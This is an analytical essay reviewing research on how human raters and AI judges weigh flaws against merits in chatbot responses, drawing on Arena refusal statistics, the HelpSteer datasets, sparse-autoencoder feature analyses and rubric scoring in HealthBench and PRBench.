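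Those four types each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, and the method could easily miss the effect of such rare errors on ratings. Hosking and colleagues used Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks every weight and sets small ones to zero. In the usual version, if errors occur independently, each weight shrinks by α/(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of texts with the error and α is a setting the researcher chooses. With their α of 0.01, the weight shrinks by 0.11 points for an error in 10% of texts and by 1.01 points for an error in 1% of texts. The rarer error could therefore lower a rating by a full point on the five-point scale and still receive a weight of zero, so the result doesn't suggest that raters tolerate harmful content.

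Factual errors, by contrast, had a weight that was low but above zero. That counts against the idea that raters punish every serious fault severely. But Hosking and colleagues didn't measure merits, so we can't say whether a factual error weighed more or less than, say, an unusually clear explanation. A penalty of 0.3 points would be small compared with the penalty for a refusal, but it could still be three times the reward for clarity.

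### What a mismatched answer does to other judgments

To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different request. A worker might see a request to summarize an article about a football match, followed by a summary of an article about interest rates. Workers rated the mismatched response below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time.

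The test also revealed a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression affects judgments of separate details. Workers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, even though neither depends on the request and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. They didn't report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors, so they weren't just marking every type of error. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide a response is bad and then expect it to contain other errors. Some workers may also have misunderstood the question and marked a true statement about interest rates as incorrect because it didn't answer the request.

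The estimated penalty for factual errors is hard to interpret because it could be biased in either direction. Workers may call a text inaccurate because it is bad in some other way (a halo effect), in which case the true penalty for factual errors would be even smaller than the estimate. But checking facts is difficult, and workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type (0.64, against 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Random mistakes in the labels would make the estimate too small.

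A halo effect could also produce something like negativity dominance, if one obvious fault made the good parts of an answer look worse. But another experiment by the same researchers suggests that merits can have halo effects too.

### Confident answers hide mistakes

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told AI models to write either cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or assertively, as if they were experts. Crowdworkers saw the responses but not these instructions. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses for each type of error, to estimate how many errors there really were.

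Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and misrepresentations than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive responses than for cautious ones. In one comparison, workers reported a higher rate of factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found a lower rate, because cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, so the lower rate isn't due to cautious models refusing more often.

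This is direct evidence that raters miss errors and that how many they miss depends on style. That can bias estimates of how much raters penalize flaws. Suppose an assertive answer has a wrong date and a cautious one doesn't. A rater who likes confident writing and overlooks the date will choose the assertive answer. In a regression that includes the error but not the tone, the wrong date will then seem to do no harm or even to help. Overall ratings in the experiment rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), although good answers may also have seemed more assertive because they were good.

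The researchers' labels aren't a perfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing. They also checked for errors more carefully than most raters would. The comparison shows how often ordinary raters overlook errors, but not how heavily they would penalize those errors if they noticed them.

### Raters with training and time to check

Correctness seems to matter far more to helpfulness ratings than coherence, complexity or verbosity does in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset NVIDIA collected from about 1,000 annotators in the United States. At least three people rated each of 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and those four attributes. The correlation with helpfulness was 0.94 for correctness, 0.50 for coherence, 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity. Squaring the first figure shows that differences in correctness could account for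 almost 90% of the variation in helpfulness.

Most responses were coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4, so coherence could explain little of the difference between them. To find how much helpfulness changes with each point of an attribute, we can multiply the correlation by the ratio of the two standard deviations.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Standard deviation | Change in helpfulness per point |
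|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

By this measure, a one-point difference in coherence goes with as large a difference in helpfulness as a one-point difference in correctness. Most responses scored near the maximum for coherence, so the differences in coherence came mainly from faults, and these faults went with substantially lower helpfulness ratings. But incoherent responses are often also incorrect, and this calculation doesn't separate the two effects.

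None of these numbers shows whether raters penalize flaws more than they reward merits, because a single correlation can't show whether a fall from 2 to 1 matters more than a rise from 2 to 3. NVIDIA has released the ratings, so a researcher could test this with penalty–reward analysis. But each annotator rated correctness and helpfulness together, so one rating may have influenced the other (a halo effect), and an answer can lose correctness points for being incomplete as well as for being wrong.

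Correctness matters much more here than factual errors did to the crowdworkers, and one reason is quality control. NVIDIA's vendor had at least two people review every annotation and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Together, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This filtering removes careless ratings, but it can also remove a minority of raters who genuinely cared less about mistakes.

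Another reason is that the annotators' guidelines made an error count for more than a typical improvement in clarity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for comparing the same responses. Raters had to put following instructions first, then correctness, then formatting and clarity, and they were supposed to search the internet when unsure about a fact. If only one answer was correct, they had to call it "much better". If both were correct but one was clearer, they normally had to call the clearer one only "better".

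The guidelines also told raters to prefer a response that corrects a false assumption in the question. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that Arena users gave little weight to whether a response corrected mistakes or biases in their questions. When users expressed an opinion, they most liked responses that supported it. Training may therefore replace raters' own preferences with the project's, as well as help them notice errors.

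### Do raters explain their choices by citing faults?

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference asked raters to explain their choices in writing. If raters mentioned faults much more often than strengths, that would at least suggest that faults came to mind more easily. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

Wang and colleagues searched 6,618 of the explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference for common words about each attribute. Words about correctness appeared in 12.9% and words about coherence in 3.5%, but these figures combine praise and criticism. From the 500 most frequent words in the explanations, the researchers picked out 17 negative ones for correctness and coherence, such as "missing", "wrong" and "vague", and 11 positive ones, such as "accurate" and "clear". Rozin and Royzman's idea of negative differentiation, that people distinguish more kinds of bad than good, would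 predict this imbalance. The negative words may still have appeared less often in total, because raters may write "accurate" far more often than all the words for inaccuracy combined.

An AI model then classified what the explanations discussed, labeling 64% as discussing how informative the responses were and only 16% as discussing how truthful they were. An explanation counts as discussing informativeness whether it praises a detailed answer or complains about a thin one, so the gap may not mean that raters thought more about content than about errors.

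The guidelines may also affect which faults and merits raters mention. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators rated each response's correctness and coherence and ticked boxes for specific features. The instructions published by Wang and colleagues included five boxes for correctness, such as "Key information is missing", and seven for coherence, and all twelve were for faults. A rater who has ticked several boxes already has a list of faults to use in the explanation, but no matching list of strengths.

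Raters following the same instructions had to consider the impact of mistakes rather than their number. In one example, an answer that names the right winner of a football tournament but gives the wrong date and city beats one with the right date and city but the wrong winner. Raters also had to ignore small typos unless the responses were otherwise equal. Arena users had no such instructions, but they also gave severe errors much more weight than minor ones. Raters who don't penalize minor errors may therefore have noticed them and reasonably judged them unimportant.

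### Changing one feature at a time

In regressions on ordinary responses, a feature's effect can be mixed up with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to increase a single feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to reduce that feature, so that both versions in a comparison had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

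People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%, not counting ties and three-way splits. They chose the more flattering version about half the time. The reward models in the study preferred a more structured version, such as one with a list, in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often.

Extra length lowered a response's score by about 0.7 log-odds and jargon lowered it by about 1.3, while structure raised it by about 2.1, so the largest effect came from a merit. However, an AI model decided how much jargon or structure to add, and nobody checked that these changes were equally large. We also can't tell whether the plain version was neutral, so someone who chose the shorter answer may have been penalizing padding or rewarding concision.

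The experiment still helps interpret the Arena votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. Jargon therefore looked like a slight merit in the training data, although it was a clear fault when the researchers isolated it, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use more technical terms. Wang and colleagues note that AI models supplied some of the preferences in the training data, so a difference between judges may also partly explain the contrast. Similarly, length was one of the properties Arena users valued most, but it was a disadvantage in the rewritten pairs. The longer Arena answers presumably contained more useful information, while GPT-4o had to lengthen its answers without changing anything else.

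A regression may underestimate how much users penalize factual errors. A detailed answer makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. If users choose it for its detail, its errors can seem harmless unless the regression measures detail accurately.

### Missing an error or not minding it

Raters may give errors little weight because they miss them or because they notice them but don't care much. If they miss them, the raters who do notice a flaw could still penalize it much more than they reward a merit, as the earlier arithmetic on unnoticed flaws showed. The second explanation would be evidence against such an asymmetry.

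Li and colleagues give an example in which some errors are easier to notice than others. A user asked for a day's itinerary in Paris with vegan meals if possible and no museums. One response included a museum and described ordinary restaurants as vegan bakeries. It also suggested a second dinner three hours after the first, at the restaurant it had recommended for lunch. Anyone who remembers the request can see that the museum is a mistake, but most people would have to look up the restaurants to know that they aren't vegan. The user voted for the other response, which was less than a third as long and had only one error, a restaurant not known to be vegan. Researchers can't tell from one vote which mistakes mattered, but they could from many such pairs if they labelled each error by how noticeable and how serious it is.

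Differences between tasks are weak evidence that errors count more when users notice them. Severe errors had the largest weight for exam questions, perhaps because many users already knew the answers. They weren't in the top three for code, where errors often don't show until someone runs it. Failures of the whole answer that users can spot without checking, such as irrelevance, also ranked high on several tasks. But severe errors ranked first for knowledge questions too, where users would presumably know the answer less often, so the pattern isn't consistent.

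Comparing the crowdworkers with NVIDIA's annotators doesn't settle the question. The annotators had time to check facts and were supposed to do so, so they probably noticed more errors. They also had to prioritize correctness, so they might have heavily penalized errors they personally didn't mind. The science and code specialists who worked on HelpSteer3-Preference should miss even fewer errors. But the project didn't have ordinary users judge the same responses without the guidelines, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from that of instructions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this either.

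A simple experiment could test, without experts, whether raters miss errors or don't mind them. Researchers would plant a factual error in one of two otherwise identical responses, ask raters to choose between them, then point out the error and ask them to choose again. Suppose the correct version won 55% of the first choices. If it won 85% of the second, most raters had missed the error and cared about it once they knew. If it won 57%, most had either already noticed the error or didn't mind it, and asking them whether they had noticed it would help to tell which.

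Pointing out an error also suggests that it ought to matter, so some raters might change their choice to please the researchers. To measure this, the researchers could point out a trivial difference, such as a synonym, in some of the pairs. They could also plant an easily overlooked merit, such as a useful warning, and point it out in the same way. The second choices would then show how much raters weigh the flaw and the merit when they know about both, though the researchers would still have to justify treating the error and the warning as equally large.

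## How much do rudeness, harm and refusal count against a response?

A chatbot that refuses to answer, swears at raters or helps plan a burglary is much harder to overlook than a wrong date, so missed flaws are less of a problem when we estimate how much these behaviours count. These behaviours also let us test the prediction from diagnosticity that moral faults outweigh moral merits.

### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

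Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined votes on nearly 50,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, then trained a language model to sort the rest by type. In an *ethical refusal*, the chatbot turns down a request as harmful or improper. In a *technical refusal*, it says it can't do what the user wants, for example because it has no access to current news. In a *disclaimer*, it mentions a concern or limitation but still attempts an answer. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) gives the results for each type. The last column is calculated from the wins and losses, without ties.

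| Response | Wins | Losses | Ties | Log-odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 0.11 |
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | 0.09 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | −0.26 |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | −1.06 |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | −1.85 |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won. Their weight of 1.85 is more than three times the 0.53 for severe errors in Li and colleagues' regression, but the comparison is rough because that regression shrank its weights and the table above makes no adjustments. The large penalty for refusals isn't evidence that raters penalize flaws more than they reward equally large merits, because a refusal gives the user nothing and so falls much further below an adequate answer than most merits rise above one.

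The gap between the two kinds of refusal is more informative, because both leave the user without an answer. In a regression that controlled for each response's length and whether its rival refused, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points and a technical one by 20. Pasch suggests that users take ethical refusals as a judgement on them, and technical ones only as an admission of a limit. But the two kinds of refusal also came from different prompts. If a chatbot says it can't look up today's news, its rival probably can't either and may have invented an answer, whereas if it declines to write an erotic story, its rival may have written exactly what the user wanted.

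Responses with ethical disclaimers did as well with Arena users as ordinary answers, although they were 6 points lower in the regression after accounting for length. Pasch also found that users penalized refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

The penalty for refusing is large enough to affect which models people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled choices on the same website. Proprietary models gave better responses than open-source ones but refused more often, so weaker open-source models could compete for risky prompts. For a user who wants an answer to such a prompt, a refusal can outweigh a model's better quality.

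*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety rules, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response. The user's intent explained only 0.04%, but it may still have affected how participants judged each type of response. If bad intent made refusals seem more appropriate and full answers equally less appropriate, the two effects would cancel out in the average.

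### Finding features without choosing them first

Pasch had to decide in advance to look for refusals. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that finds differences between responses automatically, and applied it to seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

The method turns each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it. An AI model writes a short description of each feature, such as "refuses user's request", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. A second model labels 300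 other pairs using this description, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels agree with the feature's values significantly better than chance.

Movva and colleagues use a logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects raters' choices when length stays the same. They report each effect as the difference in win rate between responses that have more of the feature than their rival and responses that have less. On Arena, the difference for refusing is −31 percentage points. Because one response wins whenever the other loses, the two win rates add up to about 100%, so the refusing response wins about 34.5% of votes and its rival 65.5%. In log-odds, that is a weight of about 0.64 against refusing.

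Pasch's figures imply that ethical refusals win only 14% of votes that aren't ties, compared with 34.5% for the refusal feature in Movva and colleagues' study. The two studies used different releases of the Arena data, but part of the gap probably comes from imprecise features. The refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, yet a separate check by an AI model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so at least 45% of the pairs with an active feature contained no explicit refusal. If the response flagged as a refusal won half of those pairs and 14% of the others, its overall win rate would be 30%, not far from 34.5%. The changes in win rate that Movva and colleagues report may therefore understate how strongly raters react to the behaviours the features describe.

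### Are the negative features stronger?

The table shows the largest effects in each dataset, in percentage points. PRISM and Community Alignment come from people who started conversations about their values, and the Reddit data comes from upvotes on people's comments. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF covers safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture of data for training language models.

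| Dataset | Strongest negative feature | Strongest positive feature | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request (−31) | headings, lists and bold type (+19) | negative |
| Community Alignment | prose instead of lists (−48) | practical answer without ethical or philosophical reframing (+36) | negative |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request (−34) | long, reflective essay (+10) | negative |
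| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests; deflects or expresses uncertainty (both −14) | neutral tone without profanity; no harmful advice (both +14) | equal |
| PRISM | answers only "yes" (−32) | informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment (+44) | positive |
| Reddit | brief reply without substance (−12) | concise, direct advice (+31) | positive |
| Tulu 3 | short, minimal reply (−34) | coherent, fluent language (+43) | positive |

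The largest effect is negative in three datasets and positive in three, with one tie, but this count means very little because the sign of a feature depends on how the AI model worded it. "Uses coherent, fluent language" at +43 is the same finding as "uses incoherent language" at −43, and PRISM's +44 for an informative answer is also a −44 for refusing or barely replying.

In five of the seven datasets, the largest contrast seems to be between an acceptable answer and a failed one, such as a refusal or a harmful or incoherent answer, rather than between a good answer and an acceptable one. The exceptions are Community Alignment, where the choice between prose and lists is a matter of style, and Reddit, where people favoured concise advice. This pattern fits the idea that flaws matter more than merits, but it could also mean that these failures are simply bigger than any merit in the data,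 since nobody has measured how far apart failed, acceptable and good answers are.

### Harm and jokes in different datasets

The next table shows how responses fared when they refused, contained harmful or sexual content, or took an informal tone. Some signs are reversed so that each number describes the behaviour at the top of its column.

| Dataset | Refusing or deflecting | Harmful or sexual content | Jokes or informality |
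|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | −31 | +14 (sexual content) | liked |
| HH-RLHF | −14 | −14 (violent or illegal requests) | disliked |
| PRISM | −44 (includes brief acknowledgments) | no such feature | −9 (informal, inflammatory or partisan) |
| Reddit | no such feature | no such feature | +7 (slang), +3 (jokes) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | −9 (includes hedging) | −34 | no such feature |
| Tulu 3 | no separate feature | +10 (instead of refusing) | +12 (humour) |

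The results given in words, without numbers, come from a second analysis, in which an AI model labelled the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes counted in a response's favor on Reddit and Arena but against it in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any of the other 11 features. The +3 for jokes on Reddit is too small to rely on by itself, since 15 Reddit features had larger effects and only 12 of the 25 were statistically significant.

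Community Alignment isn't in the table because its responses hardly differed in rudeness, harm or refusal. A single model wrote four answers that expressed diverse values, whereas PRISM's answers came from many models, some of which refused. The lack of a penalty for refusals or harm therefore isn't evidence that Community Alignment's annotators tolerate them.

On Arena, harmful and sexual content seems to win votes. Movva and colleagues inspected the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Usually, one response had refused a toxic request and the other had written something unsafe, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Sexual content also did better after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so the preference for it isn't only a dislike of refusals. But another Arena feature, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", had an effect of only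 +1. Features with such similar descriptions shouldn't give such different results, which is a reason not to take either number too literally.

These votes can strongly affect a system trained on them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Arena data and tested it on a safety benchmark where random guessing would score 25%. The model scored only 8.9%. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46.2%, with no loss on tests of other abilities.

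### Do Arena users not mind harm?

Arena users may penalize harm and still vote for a harmful answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fulfilling a request adds 2.0 to a response's score and harmful content subtracts 1.0. A user who asked for the content prefers the harmful answer to a refusal by 1.0 in log-odds, and chooses it 73% of the time. A paid annotator who judges the same pair but has no use for the content adds nothing for fulfilling the request, and chooses the harmful answer only 27% of the time. Judged by their votes alone, the two would seem to have opposite attitudes to harm, although both penalize it equally.

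Comparing a refusal with full compliance can't separate these two influences, but adding a third response would help. If someone asks how to pick a lock, one chatbot could refuse, another could explain how locks work, and a third could list the steps. Researchers could ask people who want the instructions and people who don't to compare all three, then repeat the test with a harmless request such as how to oil a lock. They could then estimate how much harm counts from the extra penalty for giving full instructions when the request is risky.

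The kind of harm also differs between datasets. The four Arena examples that Movva and colleagues print are all requests for fiction, including an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. One chatbot refused because the story implied harmful acts. In PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the most disliked features was practical advice on committing or concealing wrongdoing without getting caught (−30). Someone could enjoy a gruesome story and still object to real instructions for hiding a crime. The projects also gave raters different questions and instructions, and may have told some of them to put harmlessness first.

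The data therefore can't show that Arena users, or any other group of raters, give harm no weight. Whether a harmful response wins seems to depend on who the raters are and what they asked for. Raters in HH-RLHF even seem to dislike both engaging with violent or illegal requests and deflecting the question, each of which counted 14 points against a response.

### Moral merits that raters don't reward

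If moral faults outweigh moral merits, raters should give little credit for kindness or good causes. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability did 34 points worse than their rivals. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably isn't the main reason. In one example, a person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response said sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Movva and colleagues think such responses lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the request.

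Annotators' reactions to an emphasis on sustainability varied with their politics and country. Movva and colleagues estimate that its average weight was −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across annotators. If the weights follow a bell curve, an assumption of the model, about 10% of annotators preferred responses that emphasized sustainability, which most treated as a flaw.

There is less evidence about rudeness. In HH-RLHF, a neutral tone without profanity raised the win rate by 14 points, which implies a weight of about 0.28 against the less neutral response, while affirmation and good wishes had no measurable effect. The diagnosticity account predicts this asymmetry. In PRISM, though, the penalty and the reward were nearly equal. An inflammatory or informal tone lowered the win rate by 9 points, and generic emotional support raised it by 7 (weights of 0.18 and 0.14).

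Both comparisons are uneven. No one checked that the profanity was as unpleasant as the good wishes were pleasant, and the PRISM feature contrasts emotional support with practical advice rather than with a neutral reply. The features also achieve 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Small effects in HH-RLHF may therefore mean that the features describe that dataset poorly, not that annotators were indifferent.

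The earlier design, with one neutral response and two edited copies, would test this directly. Researchers could first have a separate group rate remarks, then choose a contemptuous one and an encouraging one that the group judged equally far from neutral. They could add each remark to a different copy of a competent reply to a request for help with a cover letter. Repeating the test with a joke in place of each remark would show whether raters penalize bad manners or anything unexpected in such a reply.

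### AI judges and refusals

Many developers now use AI models to judge responses, so it matters whether these judges treat refusals as people do. Pasch had two models vote on the same Arena pairs as users. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 12 percentage points with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and by 23 with Meta's Llama 3 70B, compared with 32 among users. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with GPT-4o, 29 with Llama and 20 among users. Both models thus penalised technical refusals more than ethical ones, while users did the opposite. Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that the judges have learned to favour their developers' safety rules. Neither judge preferred ethical refusals, however, which lost more often than they won even with GPT-4o (50% against 31%).

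*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found smaller differences between newer models and people. It used the same kind of sparse autoencoder on 27,734 pairs from Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. Fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request affected a response's win rate about 6 points less favourably when GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged than when people did. For fulfilling a potentially sensitive request, the gap was about 4 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and smaller with the other two model judges.

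We can't tell how much of this smaller gap reflects progress in the judges, because Wedgwood and colleagues pooled three datasets, one with few refusals, and held the other features constant. Their features may also be active in many pairs without a clear refusal, as in the study by Movva and colleagues, which would make people and AI judges look more alike. Replacing human raters with AI judges could still change the estimated weight considerably on a question as sensitive to context as harm.

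The same researchers also compared GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on academic and legal advice. They report that GPT-5.1 was more cautious about steps such as lawsuits and surveillance, but that it agreed with the users on only about 30% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random picks. Either GPT-5.1 and Reddit users have opposite tastes, or some of the labels are reversed, in which case agreement would be about 70%, the same as in the main dataset. Until someone checks the labels, these results are weak evidence about caution.

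### When the harm labels change

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of people's judgements of harm aren't genuine preferences. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Raters who have never thought about whether a chatbot should discuss a dangerous topic may do the same.

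Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PRISM and PluriHarms, another dataset of human judgements about AI. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A few votes can reverse a verdict when people are almost evenly split, so the 18.6% figure alone might not mean much, but the shift in mean ratings is harder to dismiss.

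If the changed labels were random mistakes, they would make harm look less important than it is. Suppose half of the responses in a dataset are harmful, raters score the harmful ones 1 point lower, and 18.6% of the labels in each half are wrong. Then 81.4% of the responses labelled harmful are actually harmful, as are 18.6% of those labelled harmless. The measured difference between the two groups is 0.63 points, over a third less than the true penalty.

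But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency pushed ratings systematically in one direction. Unlike uniform carelessness, this kind of shift can move the neutral point and so change the ratio of the flaw weight to the merit weight. For example, if a researcher counts a harm rating above 50 as a flaw, a response that averages 56 across all raters but 43 across the consistent ones would count as flawed in one analysis and acceptable in the other. Its effect on people's overall judgements would then enter the flaw weight or the merit weight, depending on which raters the researcher kept.

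Keeping only consistent raters doesn't guarantee a better answer, because they may still interpret the question differently. One rater may always take "harmful" to mean offensive while another always takes it to mean dangerous, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question wouldn't reveal the difference. Some inconsistent raters may also have real but weak preferences, and removing them would leave a group with stronger views on harm than most users have. Researchers should therefore estimate the weight of harm both with and without the inconsistent raters, and ask all raters what they understood "harmful" to mean.

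## Do experts who write scoring rubrics give faults more points than strengths?

Experts who write a rubric score faults and strengths on a single scale of points, which shows how they weigh the two more directly than a vote or a rating does. If they deducted more points for the average fault than they awarded for the average strength, that would suggest they want faults to count for more. Nobody seems to have published those averages for HealthBench or PRBench, two large public collections of rubrics, and they would be hard to interpret anyway.

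### What the point scales allow

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar collection for law and finance, for which 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The paper reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. PRBench uses HealthBench's scale of −10 to +10 points, without zero.

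Akyürek and colleagues chart how often PRBench's experts used each number of points, but they don't state what share of the criteria is negative or how large the average deduction is. In the two rubrics they print as examples, none of the 17 finance criteria and two of the 23 law criteria are negative. Two rubrics are too few to represent all 1,100, but both collections are public, so a short program could count the negative criteria in the rest.

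*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as checking for the presence of something and 22.5% as checking for its absence. This is the nearest published figure to the split between criteria that add points and criteria that deduct them, but the two splits may differ. For example, a criterion that deducts points for failing to give some advice checks whether the advice is present.

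PRBench's experts chose one of six levels of severity before they assigned points.

| Points | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +8 to +10 | critically important | the response fails without it |
| +4 to +7 | important | makes the response better but isn't required |
| +1 to +3 | slightly important | optional detail |
| −1 to −3 | slightly detrimental | minor issue or irrelevant tangent |
| −4 to −7 | detrimental | significant error in a response that is still generally valid |
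| −8 to −10 | critically detrimental | makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

The penalty levels are the same sizes as the reward levels, so a response can't lose more points for the worst fault than it gains for the most valuable strength. A lawyer who thinks citing an invented precedent does three times as much harm as citing a correct one does good can't score them −30 and +10.

The project's definitions treat faults and strengths less evenly than its point values do. If an acceptable response is the neutral point, a response that misses a "critically important" criterion falls below neutral, while one that meets it has only done what was required. These criteria therefore describe faults, even though their points are positive. Strengths that lift a response above acceptable earn at most 7 points, while faults can lower its score by up to 10. This asymmetry comes from the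 project's definitions, which the experts had to follow. Other specialists later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but they judged whether each one was well constructed, accurate and relevant, not whether it had the right number of points.

### Why the sign of a criterion misleads

A physician writing a rubric could either deduct 5 points from responses that don't advise when to seek professional help or award 5 points to responses that do. Both versions put a response with the advice 5 points ahead of one without it, but someone counting negative and positive criteria would record a fault in the first case and a strength in the second.

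Some rubrics both reward a response for including something and penalize it for leaving the same thing out. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, describes a rubric for a conversation about leg cramps. Two criteria award 9 and 10 points for telling the user when to see a doctor, and two more deduct 9 and 10 points for failing to. A response that omits all this advice therefore scores 38 points less than one that includes it, twice the difference that either pair would make alone. The Japanese reviewers deleted the negative pair as duplicates. PRBench's guidelines forbid such repetition and ask experts to describe what a response contains rather than what it lacks, so whether a PRBench criterion adds or deducts points should be somewhat more informative.

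We can compare the weights of a flaw and a merit using a pair of opposite criteria if a response can meet neither. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. A response earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in its first one or two sentences and loses 10 for never saying so. A response that says so later neither gains nor loses points on these two criteria. Measured from that baseline, the flaw and the merit have equal weight. However, 10 is the limit in either direction, so the physicians may have thought the omission deserved a larger penalty than the scale allows. The baseline is also hardly neutral, since late advice can be harmful in an emergency.

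Counting negative criteria also has a weakness because experts can only deduct points for faults they foresee. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) had oncology fellows write rubrics for 282 questions that patients and their families had sent to a pancreatic cancer charity. The 3,130 criteria include penalties for misleading content, but the researchers found that such rubrics often miss factual errors, so they looked for these separately. One model, for example, described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy. OpenAI's o3 earned the highest rubric score of the 22 models, 82.3%, yet it made factual errors more often than OpenAI's GPT models.

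An oncologist can list most of what a good answer about pain relief should contain, but not every false sentence it might contain. The Anna Karenina principle predicts this imbalance, which tends to limit the number of negative criteria in a rubric. A rubric may therefore assign few points to faults even if its author considers any factual error very serious.

### How the scoring rule changes the cost of a fault

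HealthBench and PRBench both calculate a response's score by dividing its points by the total positive points in the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train models. Suppose a rubric lists two merits, worth +9 and +6, and one fault, worth −5, so the positive total is 15. A response with only the first merit scores 9/15 = 0.60. If it also has the fault, it scores (9 − 5)/15 ≈ 0.27. A response with only the fault scores −5/15 ≈ −0.33.

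Accounts of HealthBench disagree about how it treats scores below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any response's negative score to zero. Akyürek and colleagues, citing HealthBench's creators, say that individual scores can be negative and that only a model's average is raised to zero if it falls below. Wang, Shi and colleagues also describe scores that fall below zero for serious faults. HealthBench therefore more likely applies the limit only to the average.

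| Response | Floor on the average only | Floor on each response |
|---|---|---|
| Both merits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both merits and the fault | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| First merit only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First merit and the fault | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| No merit and no fault | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The fault only | −0.33 | 0.00 |

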